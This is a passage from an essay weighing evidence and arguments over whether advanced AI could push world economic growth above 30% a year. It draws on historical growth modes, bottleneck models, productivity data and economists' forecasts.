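The answer changes if we count in doublings of output instead of years. In the series that Davidson uses, GWP rises from about $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to about $70,000 billion today, or roughly 15.4 doublings. With two changes in that span, the average is one per 7.7 doublings. At 3% growth, GWP would double about 3.2 more times by 2100, which gives a 34% chance of another change. At 2% growth, the chance is 24%. The last 120 years contain about five doublings, and the probability of seeing no change over that many is about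 51%, so the steady century is only mild evidence that changes have stopped.

| | Counting in years | Counting in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 120 quiet years | 98% | 51% |
| Chance of another change by 2100 | 1% | 34% (at 3% growth) |

Both counts are unreliable because they rest on only two events. One of these, the start of farming, falls at about the point where the output series begins, and leaving it out would roughly halve both chances of another change. Counting in years makes sense if large changes come from political accidents or plagues, and counting in doublings if they come from the build-up of people and ideas. But counting in doublings assumes that a larger economy still brings change sooner, and the demographic transition may have weakened that link.

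Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that a history of separate growth modes like Hanson's is enough to show that a century of steady growth shouldn't impose a very high burden of proof on forecasts of faster growth. He thinks this case is only a bit weaker than if growth had accelerated gradually. If we measure the modes in years, the case is much weaker, though a 1% chance is still far from zero.

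Davidson argued that history should have surprised anyone with a tiny prior on much faster growth, and he named the economist Bryan Caplan as someone who seemed to hold one. To see how badly such priors do, suppose that under one rule, any tenfold rise in growth has a one-in-a-million chance of ever happening, and under another it has a 1% chance. Growth has risen tenfold twice in the series. That record is 100 million times more likely under the second rule, so even someone who began 99.99% sure of the first should now prefer the second.

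In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* on Bet On It, Caplan assigns his "near-zero prior probability" to a much more extreme claim, Hanson's prediction that the world economy would double every month once computers could run copies of human minds. That is growth of about 400,000% a year. At 30% a year, doubling takes about two years and eight months. Caplan's general rule, that almost all fantastic claims are false, gives much less reason to dismiss the slower rate.

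Caplan would probably reject 30% too. According to the same review, even a doubling of the growth rate would be amazing, and in *Hanson's Predictions* on Bet On It, Caplan takes "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year. Past tenfold rises rule out a prior of one in a million, but they don't show that his view is too cautious. A sceptic can settle on the 1% that comes from counting in years and still think explosive growth this century very unlikely.

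## Whether the Industrial Revolution is a fair precedent for AI

Most of the important technologies since the Industrial Revolution have not sped up growth. Electricity, cars, aeroplanes and computers changed how people live, but income per person in the United States kept growing by about 2% a year. If AI resembles these technologies, it will probably keep growth going at its usual pace.

### AI compared with earlier technologies

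Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, accept that this history gives any new technology a low chance of making growth explosive. They think working fusion reactors, for instance, would be valuable but wouldn't make growth explosive. But they argue that AI able to do most or all human work would be different, because labour is the one major input an economy can't increase by spending more of its output on it. Electricity made workers more productive but didn't remove this limit, whereas AI that could replace workers would.

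They test the idea with a simple model in which technology never improves and the economy grows only by building more machines and more AI workers. They put the cost of one AI worker at about $15,000, based on estimates of how much computing a human brain does and what chips cost. Growth then exceeds 30% a year if the economy invests at least a fifth of its output, which Western countries have often done. But if the brain does ten times as much computing, which is within the range they consider, each AI worker costs $150,000 and the economy would have to invest everything it produced to grow that fast. They expect chips to get much cheaper, but they leave out the cost of robot bodies.

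This argument covers only AI that can do nearly all human work. For AI that does less, the older technologies are still the natural comparison, and they may have mattered more than the steady growth rate suggests. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later growth in total factor productivity (the output they get from a given amount of labour and equipment). On this view, electricity and computers kept growth from falling but didn't raise it, and AI could do the same for decades.

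The 87% figure is shaky, however, because it depends on machines having improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimated that gap using ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated in each period. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap falls to 0.1 points.

### Bottlenecks

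Automation has always left some tasks to people, and those tasks can limit total output. Suppose a clinic's staff perform ten equally long tasks for each patient, and machines take over nine of them and finish instantly. The staff can now spend all their time on the tenth task, so the clinic treats ten times as many patients. After that, improving the machines doesn't increase the number of patients until someone speeds up the tenth task.

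Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones built a growth model around this idea in 2017. Every task in the model is essential, so growth eventually depends on the tasks that are hardest to improve. Benjamin Jones applied the same reasoning in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's report. He notes that farming once made up about half of American output and now makes up about 2%, because farmers became so productive that food got cheap. Likewise, the number of calculations a dollar could buy rose by more than 30% a year for decades, but growth in the whole economy did not speed up.

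How much a bottleneck matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, even unlimited output from some tasks raises total output by only a limited amount. When AI takes over tasks that account for a share s of GDP and performs them without limit, while everything else stays the same, output is multiplied by

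(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use this formula to show how small the gains can be. Software is about 2% of American GDP, and unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5. Unlimited output from all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise it by 18% if σ is 0.3.

Benjamin Jones and Davidson disagreed over a larger case, in which AI does half of all tasks without limit. Jones calculated that income would rise by 50%, while Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. The formula gives Jones's answer if σ is about 0.37 and Davidson's if it is two thirds, so their disagreement is about the value of σ, which is uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a still larger case, with 90% of tasks automated.

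| Share of the economy AI does without limit | σ | Effect on output | How long growth could run at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5 | up 2% | about a month |
| One third (cognitive work) | 0.3 | up 18% | about 8 months |
| Half | 0.37 | up 50% | about 18 months |
| Half | 0.67 | 4 times as large | about 5 years |
| 90% | 0.5 | 100 times as large | about 18 years |

The last row is so much higher partly because it includes workers switching tasks. Once AI has taken over 90% of tasks, all the workers can concentrate on the remaining 10%, which accounts for a factor of ten. In the other rows, workers stay on their original tasks. If they switched in the two rows where AI does half of all tasks, final output would be twice as large as the table shows.

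Davidson's main reply to the bottleneck objection is that growth could surge before the bottleneck limits it. If people always want human carers, for example, rapid growth in everything else can still make the whole economy grow explosively while care is a small part of spending. Growth slows only when care takes up most of the budget. Benjamin Jones objects that prices fall as soon as quantities rise, so the slowdown would begin at once. The table suggests that the speed of the gain matters more than its size. A fourfold rise in output is growth of about 30% a year if it takes five years, but less than 5% a year if it takes thirty.

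Economists have not settled the value of σ. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 in their main results. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but those estimates measure how easily machines replace workers, which is not quite the same as how easily one task makes up for another.

Long-run growth also depends on whether some tasks will always need people. In the model that Jones and Tonetti use, if 5% of tasks always do, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. If machines can take over every task, growth becomes explosive. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues roughly as it has since 1950, but if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model breaks down around 2060, when income becomes infinite. Jones and Tonetti call these numbers preliminary. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a newer model by Davidson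 and co-authors in which growth can explode even with bottlenecks, if automation is fast enough.

Research has bottlenecks too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which models AI that improves AI, lists human labour, data and computing power for experiments among the inputs that could run short. Benjamin Jones points out that if an AI needs a larger particle collider to test its theories, it will have to wait until one is built. Davidson replies that ideas have become harder to find more quickly in some fields than in others. Estimates of φ are 0.8 for computer hardware and 0.85 for machine-learning software, far above the −2.1 for the American economy as a whole. The number of AI workers could therefore grow faster and faster even if progress elsewhere stayed difficult.

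### Early signs

If the economy were about to grow by 30% a year, some part of it should already be growing that fast. British manufacturing grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution had a noticeable effect on GDP.

In a 2021 paper, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this kind with seven tests of whether information technology was leading the United States towards explosive growth. The tests drew on figures for productivity, wages, the price and quantity of capital, and the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Five pointed away from explosive growth. The other two pointed towards it, but the trends were so slow that extending them would put it around 2100. Data on information technology alone were slightly more favourable but still gave no sign of explosive growth within a few decades. Davidson concluded that explosive growth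 before 2040 was less likely than he had thought, but he did not change his view of the period from 2050 to 2100.

Some of this is now out of date. Davidson's 2021 version of the objection included the claim that no sector was growing at anywhere near 30% a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that capital spending by five large technology companies rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, or by about a third each year. Forecasts put it above $800 billion in 2026. Davidson's examples of AI in use, such as translation and targeted advertising, are also dated, since AI now writes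 software and helps researchers make discoveries. Nordhaus's data end around 2014, before nearly all of these developments.

Fast growth in one sector is not enough to speed up the whole economy, as the history of computing shows. A sector that makes up 1% of the economy and grows by 30% a year would overtake the rest, which grows by 2%, in about 19 years, but only if its prices held up. Much of the current boom is also spending to build AI rather than output that AI makes possible.

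AI's effect on GDP has been small so far. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of American GDP. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the economy without the boom. He found that this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, mainly because three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brought the figure to 0.6%. The simulation leaves out any gains from using AI at work. Furman thinks such gains are beginning to appear but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

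Productivity figures are hard to interpret. American output per hour worked grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, according to Chad Syverson's *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026). It has grown faster since, by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that total factor productivity grew by 0.07% over the same year, adjusted for firms working their existing staff and equipment harder. Carollo and colleagues think the recent pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

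Jason Ma's *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026) reports a more optimistic view, that the gains from AI started to arrive in 2025. But an estimate in The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* puts productivity growth that year at about 1.9%, slightly below the long-run average.

Slow adoption could explain why such capable technology has had so little measured effect. Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"), quotes Furman's estimate that perhaps 10% of firms have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. Most have barely started, and some have become less productive while their staff experiment. Broad productivity figures still show no sign of explosive growth, as Davidson said in 2021, but they may be among the last places to show it.

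### Limits on the speed of growth

For growth to reach 30% by 2100, it would have to rise tenfold in less time than it ever has. Davidson replies that each tenfold rise has come sooner than the one before, but Benjamin Jones doubts that tenfold rises are the right measure. The ratio of modern to ancient growth depends on how fast ancient economies grew, which nobody knows. If they grew by 0.03% a year, growth has since risen a hundredfold, and if they did not grow at all, the ratio is infinite. The rise in percentage points, about 3, is far more certain. On that measure, there is a precedent for adding another 3 points, but not for adding the 27 needed to reach 30%.

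Davidson applies the same reasoning to 1600. Growth had risen by about 0.3 percentage points, so a further rise of nearly 3 points would have seemed just as far beyond precedent. He also suggests comparing only growth rates that lasted while output doubled several times, which would exclude a rate of zero. The 1600 example shows that counting in percentage points would have failed too, but not that ratios are reliable. Davidson accepts that the criticism makes him less inclined to rely on the tenfold argument.

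Jones also calculates that if income per person grew 30% a year for 25 years, it would end up about 700 times as high (he rounds this to 1,000). American incomes today are only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson replies that this comparison overstates the gap, because much past progress went into feeding more people instead of making each one richer. He thinks ten years of 30% growth would require about as much technological progress as occurred in the last century.

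He adds that incomes could rise a lot without new inventions. Some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, while world output per person is about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would multiply output by 100, and doing it in 18 years would mean growth of about 30% a year. Jones answers that corruption, conflict and weak property rights already keep poor countries from using much of the technology that exists, and that nobody has explained how AI would solve those problems. Davidson responds that AI could supply the skilled labour these countries lack. That would help, but it wouldn't address the causes Jones names.

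People who stand to lose from rapid change may also try to stop it. Airlines would not want their aircraft to become worthless, and doctors and lawyers would resist replacement. Davidson thinks this could cause long delays but not permanent ones, since a single region that allowed full automation would grow so fast that others would copy it or fall behind. Erdil and Besiroglu find a precedent in the Industrial Revolution. England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s onwards, and by the 1840s the government had given up. The comparison is imperfect because data centres are harder to smuggle than blueprints, and because England wanted to keep its new machines to itself rather than stop people using them.

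Physical limits seem further away. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that buildings and roads cover less than 2% of habitable land. They think output could grow about a hundredfold even with no gains in efficiency, which is enough for 17 or 18 years of growth at 30% a year. Practical limits may matter sooner. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and says that access to electricity and suitable sites now matters as much to AI's expansion as better chips.

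Automation could also happen too slowly to cause explosive growth. If it made the economy 10,000 times larger over 80 years at an even pace, growth would be about 12% a year, which would be extraordinary but well short of explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu think 30 to 40 years is the longest plausible gap between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation. They also expect growth to be fastest towards the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear.

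By the end of their exchange, Jones and Davidson disagreed less. Jones still found sustained growth of 30% a year very hard to believe, since a century of it would make people 250 billion times richer. But he thought such growth was more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, and Davidson agreed that longer periods were less likely. A short surge would still count as explosive growth under Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, which requires only one year in which GWP is more than 30% above its previous peak.

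### What economists expect now

Most of the forecasts economists have made recently cover a few decades at most and predict growth far below 30% a year. Furman expects American productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and rejects the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the decade after 2024. Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his assumptions and estimated 0.7 points a year.

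Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects only modest effects for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he gives the example of computers that can invert a matrix almost instantly but still need a person to decide which matrix to invert. On this account, growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such tasks.

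Erdil and Besiroglu are much less cautious. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all human work. In the blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor goes further and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario that Jones and Tonetti consider. Bayesian Investor attributes the difference to expecting automation much earlier than Jones and Tonetti do.
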